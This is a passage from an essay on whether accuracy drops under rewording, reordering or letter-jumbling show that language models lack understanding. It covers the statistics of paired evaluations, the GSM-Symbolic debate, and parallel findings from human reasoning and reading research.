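The changes nearly cancelled out. In 278 pairs the model went from right to wrong, and in 314 from wrong to right. *McNemar's test*, the standard test for paired results of this kind, uses only the pairs that changed. If neither version were easier, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction, like a coin toss. With $b$ losses and $c$ gains, the test statistic is

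$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(36-1)^2}{592} \approx 2.07$$

Chance alone would produce a value at least this large about 15% of the time, so there is no good evidence that one version was easier for GPT-5-mini.

Most of the changed answers probably had nothing to do with the altered text. When Jiang and Zhai sent GPT-5-mini the same prompt twice, it gave the same answer only 75.1% of the time, because the models chose their words partly at random. So about 25 of the 32.9 points would have occurred without any change to the text. A model that knew the answers to half of the problems and guessed the rest would behave much like this, scoring 75% and contradicting itself on a quarter of the problems.

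GPT-4.1 was steadier. It changed 3.6% of its answers when given the same prompt again and 12.1% when given the matched version, so most of those changes seem to come from the new wording or order. Jiang and Zhai caution that subtracting one figure from the other gives only an approximate result, because the altered text may also make a model less certain of its answer.

Similar shares of changed pairs can also mean very different things. With high reasoning effort and 2,048 people, GPT-5.4 got exactly one version right in 33% of the pairs, almost the same share as GPT-5-mini. But its accuracy fell from 94.0% to 65.0%, which implies 62 losses and only 4 gains in the 200 pairs. McNemar's statistic is then about 49, far too large to be due to chance.

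A model can also have high invariance and low accuracy. With low reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 gave the same answer to both versions in 82.5% of the same 2,048-person pairs, more than at any other effort level, but it scored only 64.5% and 53.0% on the two versions. It got both versions wrong in about a third of the pairs. A model that always answers "yes" would have perfect invariance and 50% accuracy, so Jiang and Zhai also report a version of invariance that subtracts the agreement expected from such a bias.

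### Which alteration matters?

The matched versions combine reordering with rewording. To separate their effects, Jiang and Zhai applied each change on its own to the same problems. For each altered version, the table shows the percentage of answers that were correct and the percentage that agreed with the model's answer to the original. On the originals, GPT-4.1 scored 93.1% and GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, scored 94.1%.

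| What changed | GPT-4.1 accuracy | GPT-4.1 agreement | GPT-5 accuracy | GPT-5 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same prompt again) | 93.4 | 96.4 | 95.0 | 93.7 |
| Sentences reshuffled | 93.2 | 92.6 | 93.6 | 91.1 |
| A quarter of sentences reworded | 92.6 | 91.3 | 89.3 | 87.8 |
| Half reworded | 90.3 | 89.9 | 84.8 | 85.5 |
| All reworded | 84.1 | 80.2 | 82.4 | 81.4 |
| All reworded and reshuffled | 84.1 | 79.7 | 82.9 | 81.2 |

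Rewording every sentence lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by 9.1 points more than reshuffling the sentences did, and GPT-5's by 11.2 points more. Researchers who reported only the combined drop could easily have mistaken an effect of wording for an effect of sentence order. Reshuffling did have some effect. GPT-4.1 changed 7.4% of its answers after a reshuffle, about twice as many as when it received the same prompt again, but the gains and losses in accuracy balanced.

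Reshuffling may have had little effect because the questions always concern the two people at the ends. It would hardly affect a model that just looks up the one sentence about the person at the front, whereas rewording can change that sentence. A cruder shortcut would be to assume that a person is at the front if their only sentence names them first. This rule works on every original problem, whatever the order of the sentences, and fails on every fully reworded one. GPT-4.1 got 84.1% of the fully reworded problems right, so it can't have relied on this rule alone, but it may have used it for some answers.

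The choice of vocabulary can reverse the sign of the drop. With "in front of" and "behind", GPT-4.1 lost 3.3 points between the originals and the matched versions. With "left" and "right", where the original wording biased it towards "yes", it gained 12.9 points. GPT-5 likewise lost 7.0 points with the first pair and gained 9.6 with the second. The vocabulary also changes which model looks better. Qwen3.5-27B was well behind GPT-4.1 on "in front of" (81.4% against 93.1% on the originals) but well ahead on "left" (86.2% against 70.9%).

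Qwen3.5-27B reached 87.1% accuracy on comparisons that used invented words, such as "more zorbic than". But no tested model did much better than a biased guesser on invented directions such as "vorpward of", even though the prompt explained how to reverse them.

The change in accuracy also depends on which sentences the program rewords. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 scored 77.1% on the original problems. On reworded versions of the same problems, it scored 82.6% (a gain of 5.5 points) when the reworded sentences all described the back part of the line, and 74.9% (a loss of 2.2 points) when they were spread along it.

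This complicates the result at 2,048 people. Up to 1,024, more reasoning almost eliminated the difference between versions. Low effort raised GPT-5.4's invariance from 79.2% to 96.0%, and high effort raised it to 99.4%. But in those versions the program reworded only the back part of the line, so the sentence about the person at the front kept its original wording unless every sentence was reworded. At 2,048, the program reworded each sentence with a probability of one half. The large drop at that size may therefore come from the new rewording method as well as from the greater length. A model that looked up the sentence about the front of the line would be vulnerable to this change in method.

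### GSM-Symbolic and its critics

The best-known argument from accuracy drops to a lack of reasoning comes from *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), which turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and filled each template with new names and numbers 50 times. The steps of the solution stay the same, but new numbers usually change the correct answer, so this is not strictly a meaning-preserving perturbation. Most of the 25 models tested scored lower on the variants. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that language models cannot do genuine logical reasoning and instead try to reproduce steps from their training data.

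They also found it notable that scores varied so much between the 50 sets of 100 problems. For Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google, the best and worst sets were more than 12 points apart. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov replied in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025) that this much variation is expected. If a model has a 79% chance of solving each problem, independently of the others, its scores on sets of 100 should have a standard deviation of about 4 points. The observed standard deviation was 3. Among 50 sets, the best and worst are typically about four and a half standard deviations apart, so a gap of 12 points is not unusual.

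When they tested the decline itself, 21 of the 25 models showed no statistically significant difference between originals and variants, 3 did significantly worse on the variants and 1 did significantly better. Two of the four significant results look doubtful for another reason. Mirzadeh and colleagues' table gives Gemma 7B and its instruction-tuned version the same score and spread on the variants, 25.6 ± 3.25, although their scores on the originals are 50% and 33%. Llama 3 8B, the model that improved, also has the same figures on the variants as its instruction-tuned version. Somebody probably copied these figures by mistake.

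Mirzadeh and colleagues answered with their own test, in which the decline was significant for most of the models they examined. It compares the 50 variant scores with the score on the original 100 problems and treats the original score as exact. They acknowledged that their results would not be significant under their critics' assumptions. Treating the original score as exact is defensible if one cares only about those 100 problems, but a claim about whether models can reason concerns problems in general, of which the 100 originals are only a small sample. The critics, however, had no results for individual problems, so their test treats the originals and variants as unrelated groups. It is therefore likely to miss a modest decline, and a nonsignificant result does not mean that there was none.

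Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, got around this by running 20 of the open-weight models again. Their statistical model is

$$\log\frac{P(\text{correct})}{1 - P(\text{correct})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 V + u_t$$

where $V$ is 1 for a variant and 0 for an original, and $u_t$ represents the difficulty of template $t$. The coefficient $\beta_1$ then measures how much harder the variants are than the originals of the same problems. It was significant for 8 of the 20 models before any correction for testing so many. Chance would produce about one such result in 20, so there was probably a real effect in some models, but a much less general one than the original study implied.

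The effect sometimes reflected harder arithmetic rather than reasoning, because the variants contain larger numbers than the originals. In one template, the original problem has 62 toys, but the variants have between 100 and 500. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, would get all three calculations in this problem right 82.1% of the time with the larger numbers and 86.6% with more suitable ones. That difference of 4.5 points is close to the model's overall drop of 5.9 points, although it comes from only one template. When Długosz and colleagues controlled for the size of the numbers, the effect was no longer significant in four of the eight models. For Phi-2, it also disappeared when the model wrote a program to do the calculations.

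All of these models are small by the standards of late 2026. Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, tested the newer Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 of the variants. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, its accuracy fell from 97.9% on the originals to 96.6%, a drop of 1.3 points. It lost 18 answers and gained 5. With so few changes, one can calculate the chance of such an imbalance exactly, and it is about 1%. (The paper's own p-value of 0.096 is for a different question, whether three ways of prompting the model differ from each other.)

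However, this calculation treats the 1,000 pairs as independent, although they come from at most 100 templates. A single awkward template can contribute many of the changes. When Claude solved the problems by writing a program in one go, it lost 31 answers in total, and it failed 9 of the 11 variants of one problem about corn and cannoli. The variants were also public before Claude's training period ended, so Claude may have seen some of them. Its drop is weak evidence in either direction, but it is far smaller than the collapse people often associate with GSM-Symbolic.

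### How much can thirty problems show?

A common remedy for related problems is to widen the error estimate. If each template has $m$ variants and the results within a template have a correlation of $\rho$, the usual formula underestimates the variance by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With 50 variants per problem and a correlation of only 0.2, the factor is 10.8. The 5,000 variants contain about as much information as 460 independent problems, and the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in a score, is 3.3 times what the simple formula gives. An increase of this size is realistic. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for such comparisons, reports that standard errors can more than triple when the calculation accounts for repeated answers to the same problem. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical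 evaluations understate standard errors by 40 to 60%.

Robustness tests that use a single year of the AIME, such as that of Golikov and colleagues, have too few problems by contrast. Each of the 30 problems is worth 3.3 points, so GPT-5.4's average drop of 3% on their scrambled texts equals about one problem. If a model attempts each problem once and solves half of them, its score has a standard error of 9 points. McNemar's test on single attempts needs at least six losses and no gains to reach the usual 5% threshold, so it can't detect any drop smaller than 20 points.

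Repeated attempts help, but only up to a point. Suppose that the model has a chance $p_i$ of solving problem $i$, and attempts each of $n$ problems $K$ times. The standard error of its average score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}(p_i)}{n} + \frac{\operatorname{mean}[\,p_i(1-p_i)\,]}{nK}}$$

The first term comes from which problems happen to be on the exam, and more attempts don't reduce it. The second comes from random variation between attempts at the same problem, and it shrinks as $K$ grows. If a model has a 90% chance on 15 of the problems and a 10% chance on the other 15, going from 1 attempt to 16 reduces the standard error from 9.1 points to 7.4, and infinitely many attempts would only reduce it to 7.3.

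Pairing is much more effective, because both versions use the same 30 problems. If scrambling the text reduced every $p_i$ by the same small amount, the differences in difficulty would cancel out, and with 16 attempts per version the standard error of the drop would be about 2 points. Treating the two versions as separate exams would give a standard error of more than 10 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends both repeated answers and question-level comparisons. Scrambling will lower accuracy on some problems more than others, so the gain from pairing is smaller than in this example. Even a precisely measured drop on one exam may not predict the drop on another well.

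### Points, percentages and the ends of the scale

Published drops are hard to compare because "a drop of 10%" can mean ten percentage points or a tenth of the model's correct answers. On the GSM-Symbolic variants, Mistral 7B v0.3 fell from 44.0% to 40.0% and Gemma 2 27B from 92.0% to 88.3%. The losses are almost equal in percentage points, but Mistral lost 9% of its correct answers and Gemma lost 4%. Gemma's errors, however, increased by 46%, and Mistral's by only 7%. Although all three measures are valid, a reader who sees only one could be misled about which model is more robust.

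Figures also get mixed up when later papers repeat them. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* reports a drop of over 30% on R-GSM, Chen and colleagues' set of reordered word problems. GPT-3.5-turbo had the largest drop on R-GSM, losing 15.5 points, or 23% of its correct answers. The 30-point drop was PaLM 2-L's, on logic problems with the rules in reverse order.

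When a model's accuracy is close to 0% or 100%, a real increase in difficulty may barely change it. Suppose an alteration halves the odds of a correct answer. A model that solves 50% of the originals falls to 33%, a loss of nearly 17 percentage points. A model that solves 98% falls to 96%, and one that solves 4% also loses only about 2 points. Small drops at either end therefore don't show that the alteration was harmless, and comparing drops in percentage points can exaggerate the difference in robustness between a strong model and a middling one. The formula Długosz and colleagues used avoids part of this problem because it measures changes in the odds.

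Random guessing on yes/no questions gives about 50% accuracy. On "in front of", Qwen3.5-9B dropped from 55.6% on the original version to 53.3% on the matched version, and GPT-4.1 dropped from 93.1% to 89.8%. Qwen lost about 40% of its accuracy above guessing, while GPT-4.1 lost 8%. But Qwen's drop is small enough to be due to chance, which is a good reason not to calculate such ratios for a model whose accuracy is close to 50%.

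### When the rewrite changes the problem

The calculations so far assume that the answer key is still correct for the altered problems. If a share $e$ of the rewrites changes the answer or makes it ambiguous, a model with accuracy $A$ will score about $(1-e)A$, even if the new wording itself causes no errors. With 10% faulty rewrites, a model at 95% would lose 9.5 percentage points for this reason alone.

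This may have happened in attempts to repeat the most dramatic part of GSM-Symbolic. Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause to math problems that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis over three days, and five of them are "a bit smaller than average". Two models subtracted the five small kiwis from the total. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% on the ordinary variants to 63.1% on the problems with an extra clause.

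The researchers did not release these problems, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes a new set in the same style, for which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 usable clauses. When GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted the new problems in March 2026, accuracy again fell sharply. But when GPT-5.5 checked the clauses, it judged only 117 of them to be irrelevant. One rejected clause said that officials had reviewed three baskets in a basketball game and counted them as two-pointers instead of three-pointers, which plausibly changes the score. On the 117 remaining problems, the models' accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, and none of the drops was distinguishable from zero.

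The experiment is good evidence that ambiguous clauses can produce a large drop, but it is less conclusive about clauses like the one about the kiwis. A clause that confuses one language model may well be classified as ambiguous by another, so the check could have removed some of the hardest fair problems along with the faulty ones. The two models used as checkers also differed widely, with one keeping 12% of the clauses and the other 36%. With 117 problems, the test could miss a drop of a few points.

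The answer keys to these problems can also be wrong. In one problem that Claude Haiku 4.5 failed in every version that Kutakh tried, Pat has a flower bed 111 feet long, and each plant is a foot wide with 1.5 feet between plants. Pat already has 17 plants and wants to know the cost of the rest at $6 each. The key says $342, which one gets by dividing 111 by 1.5 and ignoring the width of the plants. Claude's answer was about $162, presumably from allowing 2.5 feet for each plant. The correct answer is $168, because the last plant needs no gap after it and 45 plants fit. Claude's answer is slightly wrong, but it rests on a better interpretation of the problem than the key does. An error in the key that affects both versions adds to $D$ but doesn't change the drop, so one has to read the failures to find it.

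A machine-written rewrite can also make a problem easier. In *Brittlebench*, GPT-4o paraphrased questions from six multiple-choice collections. Most of the open-weight models scored higher on the paraphrases, by up to 1.8 points, but typing errors and similar changes to words lowered every model's score. Claude 4.5 Opus lost 0.1 points on the paraphrases, and GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, lost 5.0. *Brittlebench* suggests that GPT-4o may have standardised the language, or that models do better on text written by a model. If so, a model's score may stay the same under paraphrase because a gain from the simpler language offsets a loss from the unfamiliar wording.

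## Do people who understand a problem also depend on its presentation?

People who understand a problem still depend on its presentation. In several experiments, students and children made more errors or needed more time when researchers changed the wording or the order of the sentences or letters. So the first step of the argument from accuracy drops, that comprehension does not depend on wording or order, holds for people only as a rough generalisation. This doesn't show that language models comprehend anything, because a model and a person can fail on the same problem for different reasons.

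### Keywords that mislead

Hegarty, Mayer and Monk (1995), in *Comprehension of Arithmetic Word-Problems*, described the two strategies that the Thomas problem illustrates. One is to calculate straight from the numbers and keywords, which they called *direct translation*, and the other is to build a *problem model* before calculating.

Misleading wording can help distinguish comprehension from reliance on keywords. Van der Schoot, Bakker Arkema and colleagues (2009), in *The consistency effect depends on markedness in less successful but not successful problem solvers*, illustrate this with prices in two shops. Suppose that wine costs 7 euros a bottle at Aldi and 2 euros more at Boni, and the task is to find the price of four bottles at Boni. "More" suggests addition, which gives 9 euros a bottle and 36 in total. If the problem instead says that wine costs 7 euros at Aldi, which is 2 euros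 less than at Boni, the answer is still 36, but a solver who subtracts at the word "less" gets 20. People generally make more errors and take longer when the keyword suggests the wrong operation.

Hegarty and colleagues counted students as unsuccessful if they made errors on such misleading problems. They compared where successful and unsuccessful students looked while reading, and how well they later remembered the meaning and the exact wording. The unsuccessful students looked more at the numbers and at terms such as "less than", according to *The Development of Strategies for Solving Arithmetic Word Problems* (2023). Hegarty and colleagues concluded that these students relied on direct translation, while the successful ones built a problem model. They used the errors only to group the students, and drew their evidence about strategies from eye movements and memory. Most perturbation experiments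 on language models have no comparable evidence.

The two kinds of solver are not very sharply divided, though. Van der Schoot and colleagues tested 60 Dutch pupils aged 10 to 12 and compared the 20 most accurate with the 20 least accurate. The weaker pupils reread the relevant parts of the problem more often and for longer when "more than" was misleading than when the wording was helpful, but they made no more errors. When "less than" was misleading, they made more errors and did not reread more.

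Van der Schoot and colleagues conclude that the weaker pupils could also build a problem model, but did so only with "more than", the easier phrase to process. An examiner who had used only "less than" would have seen a large drop in accuracy and could easily have concluded that these children never thought about the situation.

### Sentences with nothing to attach to

Sentence order matters to people too. Suppose three sentences describe a bakery, a bank, a café and a school standing in a row from left to right. Ehrlich and Johnson-Laird compared three sentence orders for such descriptions in 1982. Knauff, Rauh and colleagues report those results in *Continuity Effect and Figural Bias in Spatial Relational Inference* (1998), along with a similar experiment they ran with 36 students.

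| Order | Example | Errors, 1982 (%) | Errors, 1998 (%) | Time on third sentence, 1998 (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | bakery–bank, bank–café, café–school | 37 | 39.7 | 10.9 |
| Semi-continuous | bank–café, café–school, bakery–bank | 39 | 40.1 | 14.4 |
| Discontinuous | café–school, bakery–bank, bank–café | 60 | 50.0 | 19.5 |

In the first two orders, each new sentence mentions something the reader has already placed, so the reader can keep extending a single layout. In the discontinuous order, the first two sentences have nothing in common, so the reader has to remember two separate fragments until the third sentence connects them. The students in the 1998 study slowed down most at that third sentence. The semi-continuous order also slowed them down at the third sentence, but did not lead to significantly more errors.

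Chen and colleagues' measure of order, Kendall's tau, can't distinguish the hard order from the easy one. Compared with the continuous order, the semi-continuous and discontinuous orders each keep one pair of sentences in the same relative order and reverse two, so both have

$$\tau = \frac{1-2}{3} = -\frac{1}{3}$$

People seem to depend more on whether a sentence connects to something they already know than on how far the list departs from an ideal sequence. A completely reversed list keeps these connections because neighbouring sentences stay next to each other. If the same were true of language models, it might explain why GPT-4-turbo proved more conclusions from backward lists of rules than from partly shuffled ones, at least where the rules formed a single chain. PaLM 2-L doesn't fit this explanation, since it did worst on the backward lists.

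Knauff and colleagues consider the order effect clear evidence that people combine the sentences into one representation, which psychologists call a *mental model*. The effect alone seems to be weaker evidence than that. A rival theory holds that people keep the sentences separate and apply rules of inference to them, and someone who reasons this way might also find it awkward to start with two unconnected facts.

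*Mental Models in Spatial Reasoning* (Knauff et al., 1998) describes an earlier, more convincing experiment. People were given descriptions that allowed several arrangements of objects, and they gave one possible relation for each of three pairs. If they had worked out each pair separately, each answer could have fitted the description even though the three could not all be true together. The researchers chose problems where this was likely to happen. Yet when all three answers were correct, they nearly always fitted a single arrangement.

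The way people remember descriptions also suggests that they form an overall picture, but not always. *The Form and Function of Mental Models* (Johnson-Laird, 1981) reports an experiment in which 20 people heard where some objects lay on a table and judged whether a diagram matched. Half of the descriptions allowed only one layout, and the other half, which differed by a single word, allowed two. In an unexpected memory test afterwards, the participants ranked four descriptions by how closely each resembled the one they had heard.

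When a description fit only one layout, people ranked both the original description and another that followed from it above two false ones in 88% of trials, compared with 58% when it fit two layouts. They remembered the wording better when there were two layouts, ranking the original above the one that followed from it in 88% of trials, compared with 68% when there was one.

In Johnson-Laird's explanation, people build a model of the layout and forget the wording, but abandon the model for something closer to the words once a description becomes ambiguous. The one-word change was not a meaning-preserving perturbation, but the result suggests that the same person can have a holistic representation of one description and not of another that looks almost identical.

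The theory that people build integrated mental models of a problem predicts that the order of information will affect how well they solve it, because some orders make the model harder to build. An order effect in a language model is therefore not evidence against integration by itself, since a system with limited capacity that tried to integrate every problem would also show one.

### When a different order helps

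The theory also predicts that an unusual order can help. People find *modus tollens* (if the alarm is on, the light is lit; the light is not lit; so the alarm is off) harder than the direct inference from "the alarm is on" to "the light is lit". According to mental model theory, they first imagine only the case in which the alarm is on and the light is lit, and the second premise is about a case they haven't yet considered.

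Girotto, Mazzocco and Tasso (1997), in *The effect of premise order in conditional reasoning*, predicted that people would do better if they read "the light is not lit" before the rule, because they would then have to consider the unlit case from the start. This order did produce significantly more valid conclusions. It made no difference to the direct inference, which doesn't require the unlit case. It also had no effect when the rule said "the alarm is on only if the light is lit", a wording that brings the unlit case to mind anyway. A general preference for one order would not easily explain this pattern.

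In two further experiments, the order of the premises did not significantly affect how often people committed the standard fallacies with "if". Reversing the premises did significantly reduce fallacies in most of the language models tested in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*. The two studies used different problems, so the comparison is only weak evidence that order affects people and models differently.

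Relevance theory, an account of how people decide which information is worth processing, offers another explanation of the human results besides mental models. In *The mental model theory of spatial reasoning re-examined*, van der Henst (1999) compared two kinds of ambiguous spatial problem and found, as relevance theory had led him to predict, that people did better when the sentence that caused the ambiguity came last. Both kinds should require two mental models, so the number of models can't explain the difference. Under either theory, the order of the sentences should affect even competent reasoners.

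### Jumbled letters

Rayner, White and colleagues (2006) found in *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres* that words are harder to read when their letters are jumbled. They were testing a claim from a text that circulated widely online in the early 2000s. The text, itself written in jumbled spelling, said Cambridge researchers had found that the position of letters inside a word doesn't matter for reading, but there was no such research.

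People read normal text at 255 words a minute, according to *jumbled letters*, a blog post by antmarakis. They read 11% slower (227 words a minute) when letters were jumbled in the middle of words, 26% slower (189) when they were jumbled at the end, and 36% slower (163) when they were jumbled at the start. The readers still did fairly well on comprehension questions.

Reading speed differs between the versions even though their sentences mean the same thing. Pagán, Blythe and Liversedge (2020) likewise describe earlier studies of adults in which swaps at the beginning of a word disrupted reading most. A reader with unlimited time might get the same comprehension score on all four texts, but one with a strict time limit would probably do worst on the last. Whether jumbling causes an "accuracy drop" in people therefore depends partly on how much time the experimenter allows.

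We can't tell from these results how people would do on the Robust Reasoning Benchmark, which spells whole words backwards or spreads their letters over a grid. Golikov and colleagues call such texts "cognitively trivial" for a person who has pen, paper and the decoding rule, but they report no test with people. They are probably right that a patient person could decode a rail fence cipher correctly, but it is much less certain that their exam score would stay the same.

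The AIME gives candidates three hours for 15 problems, or 12 minutes per problem. If a problem has 300 characters and a candidate copies one character per second out of the grid, copying takes five minutes. Most candidates would solve fewer problems, and some would miscopy an exponent, but that wouldn't mean they had stopped understanding mathematics. With unlimited time and a chance to check their copies, they might do almost as well as usual, so anyone making a claim about what people can do with pen and paper should state the time limit.

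### What a fair comparison requires

These cases all involve the distinction between competence and performance. Johnson-Laird gives a simple example of the effect of time. On the easiest kind of syllogism, students in Milan drew a valid conclusion 80% of the time, while another group of Italians, who had only ten seconds for each response, did so 62% of the time. The groups contained different people, but the most likely reason for the gap is the time limit, not a poorer grasp of logic.

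In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) argues that research comparing people and machines has neglected the difference between lacking knowledge and being unable to show it. The main examples come from image classification, where some researchers have made comparisons fairer by placing equivalent constraints on both. For a word problem, the relevant constraints include the instructions, the amount of practice, the time available and whether there is somewhere to write.

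Unfair comparisons can favour either people or models. In Jiang and Zhai's test about people standing in a line, GPT-4.1 was 98.3% accurate when there were four people. The students in Knauff and colleagues' experiment, who also had to relate four things, were only about 60% accurate even with the sentences in the easiest order. But they saw each sentence on a separate screen and answered from memory, so they also had to remember which colour stood for which object. They had to work out all three unstated relations, each of which could be any of 13, such as "overlaps from the left". GPT-4.1 could see the whole text and answered one yes/no question, which a single well-chosen sentence could settle. The gap of nearly 40 points is therefore very weak evidence about who understands spatial order better.

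The students had the advantage of practice before the test, which language models often lack. They practised the 13 relations with feedback for 15 to 30 minutes, until they had used each one correctly in three consecutive rounds, and then solved six practice problems.

Andrew Lampinen showed how much preparation can matter in *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?* (2022). Earlier research had suggested that models were less reliable than people on sentences with one clause nested inside another, but the people had received instructions and training and the models had not. When Lampinen gave large models a short prompt with examples, they outperformed the people. His reanalysis of the human data also suggested that the participants may have been guessing on the hardest sentences at first.

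Buckner, in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, calls one source of unfairness *anthropofabulation*, the habit of judging machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. Buckner argues that critics examine the machine's result sceptically but rarely look as hard at the human standard. The first step of the argument from accuracy drops is open to this mistake because it compares a model's measured score with an untested ideal reader. A more defensible claim is that someone who understands a problem can solve all its equivalent versions under suitable conditions, with enough time, clear instructions and a place to write. A researcher who relies on this claim has to specify the conditions and show that the model had them.

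### Excuses that a machine lacks

A critic can reply that the strongest models already work under good conditions. The usual explanation of the human order effect is that people have limited memory for sentences they have read only once. A language model keeps the whole problem in its input, and even Ok and Lee's small models rarely forgot the answer options. With a long chain of thought, a model can also copy out the sentences in a better order, as a person with paper would. If it still fails after a simple reordering, its defenders can't excuse the failure just by citing students who had to remember three sentences shown on separate screens.

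The reply works well against anyone who excuses a model merely because people make mistakes too. It works less well where the model faces a difficulty that people don't have, such as broken-up tokens or text that runs down the columns of a grid. A model that has room to write also may not use it well.

When models have room to reason, their behaviour can resemble people's. With medium reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 wrote an average of 1,641 tokens on Jiang and Zhai's original problems and 2,718 on the matched versions, although its accuracy was about 99% on both. Similarly, the students spent longer on the semi-continuous order without making more errors, probably because they were fitting a late sentence into a layout. GPT-5.4 may also have been reconstructing the line, or it may have needed more tokens to find and interpret the one sentence that settles the question, and either process would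 produce much the same accuracy and token counts.

The same caution applies to errors. If a child and a language model both answer 20 in the wine problem, both presumably subtracted when they should have added. The child may have done so because two shops and a reversed comparison were too much to keep in mind, and might answer correctly after drawing the two price tags. The model may have learned from many school problems that "less" usually goes with subtraction, and a drawing would help only if the model stopped using that cue.

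## Does stable accuracy show that a model has understood?

Stable accuracy doesn't by itself show that a model has understood a problem. A model can keep its score by relying on one telling detail, remembering the item, or turning the altered text back into a familiar form. Stability is better evidence of understanding if the researcher specified beforehand which changes should alter the answer, and the model's answers change in those cases.

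### A test that no model could pass

Golikov and colleagues expect a model that understands mathematics to keep its accuracy on scrambled text. In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) shuffled the words of sentences and argued nearly the reverse. They said a model that truly understands language should reject the shuffled sentences, or perform at chance if it has no option to reject them.

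Each expectation makes some sense for its own test, since Golikov and colleagues supply a rule for undoing the scrambling and Pham and colleagues don't. But together they let a critic count either result against the model. The critic can attribute a drop in accuracy to dependence on sequence, and stable accuracy to treating the text as a *bag of words*, a record of which words occur that ignores their order.

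On any one test, the two outcomes can't both count against understanding. Let $U$ be the hypothesis that the model understands the problems. Then

$$P(U) = P(U \mid \text{drop})\,P(\text{drop}) + P(U \mid \text{no drop})\,P(\text{no drop})$$

The probability of $U$ before the test is a weighted average of its probabilities after a drop in accuracy and after no drop, so if one is lower than the average, the other must be higher. If a drop is evidence against understanding, stable accuracy must therefore be evidence for it, even if only slight.

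Experimenters can avoid this problem by predicting the right response to each change before they test it. Moving a sentence of the Thomas problem should leave the answer at 240. Swapping the nouns in "the chef chopped the onion" should change the answer to "What was chopped?" A rule that follows the order of the text will tend to fail the first test, and a bag-of-words model will certainly fail the second.

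In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) predicted how different models would judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither when the words of both are shuffled. A model that treated shuffled text as meaningless would always answer "neither". One that tried to interpret it and failed would spread its answers evenly over the three options. A bag-of-words model would give the same answers as before the shuffle.

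RoBERTa, a successor of BERT, matched none of these predictions. On pairs it had originally classified correctly, it got 70.7% of the shuffled versions right, whereas a bag-of-words model would have got 100%. The study's better-known figure is that RoBERTa got at least one of 100 shuffled versions right for 98.7% of the pairs, compared with 90.6% accuracy on the originals. Random guessing would score even higher on this measure, because the chance of missing all 100 is $(2/3)^{100}$, which is practically zero. Averaged over all the shuffled versions, RoBERTa's accuracy works out at about 67%, so shuffling lowered it by more than 20 points. However, RoBERTa was very confident in its correct answers, so it was not simply guessing.

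Two human experts scored 58% and 38% on 200 of the shuffled pairs. The researchers had chosen only pairs that RoBERTa got right, so the comparison exaggerates the model's lead over the experts.

### Shuffled words and the reply

Pham and colleagues tested BERT, RoBERTa and a similar model on tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests that was standard at the time. In five of the six yes/no tasks, the models kept between 76% and 89% of their correct answers when the words of one sentence were shuffled. In the sixth task, which was to judge whether a sentence was grammatically acceptable, the models classified most of the shuffled sentences as unacceptable, so they could evidently detect the disorder when the task depended on it.

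The models may have been right to keep their answers in the other tasks. One task asked whether a film review was positive, and the scrambled sentence "'s thrilling film are performances the" still sounds like praise. A sensible person who had to choose would say "positive" rather than guess at random.

Swapping two nouns is a fairer test, because the result is usually a grammatical sentence with a different meaning, such as "How can smoking cancer give you lung marijuana?" After such swaps, the models kept 87% of their correct answers on whether two questions were duplicates. Half of the pairs were not duplicates before the swap, so a model that noticed every change of meaning would have kept little more than half. This result suggests that the models relied heavily on matching words.

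In a companion study, *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) went further and trained RoBERTa from scratch on sentences with their words in random order, then adapted it to each task with normal text. On average, it scored only 3.3 points lower than a model trained on normal text throughout. They suggested that either the tasks were poor tests of understanding or human understanding depends less on word order than linguists had thought.

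Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, replied that the shuffled training text still contained information about order. The earlier researchers had shuffled words before splitting them into tokens, so the tokens within each word stayed in order. Short sentences also kept some of their original word pairs by accident. A simple classifier using the internal values of the model trained on shuffled text could tell which of two words came first in a normal sentence 65 to 72% of the time. Its accuracy was about 81% with the ordinary model, and little better than chance with a model that had no information about position.

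They also found tasks on which shuffled training did more harm. One is to work out who "he" is in sentences such as "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him". Without their order, the words don't show who explained the theory. Accuracy on a set of such problems fell from 73.5% to 62.9%, and accuracy on a reading-comprehension test fell from 72.8% to 60.4%.

Another reason for the small drops is that shuffling words disturbs a text less than it seems to. *Local Structure Matters Most* (Clouâtre, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of shuffling "The scholar is typesetting" into "scholar typesetting is The", which moves characters far from their places but leaves most of them next to the same neighbours. Swapping neighbouring characters instead gives "heT cshlori sa typeesttnig", which hardly moves the characters but breaks up most of the original pairs.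 Across 50 versions of the GLUE tests, the models' accuracy depended closely on how many pairs of neighbouring characters survived, and only weakly on how far the characters had moved. A stable score may therefore mean only that the perturbation left intact whatever the model was using.

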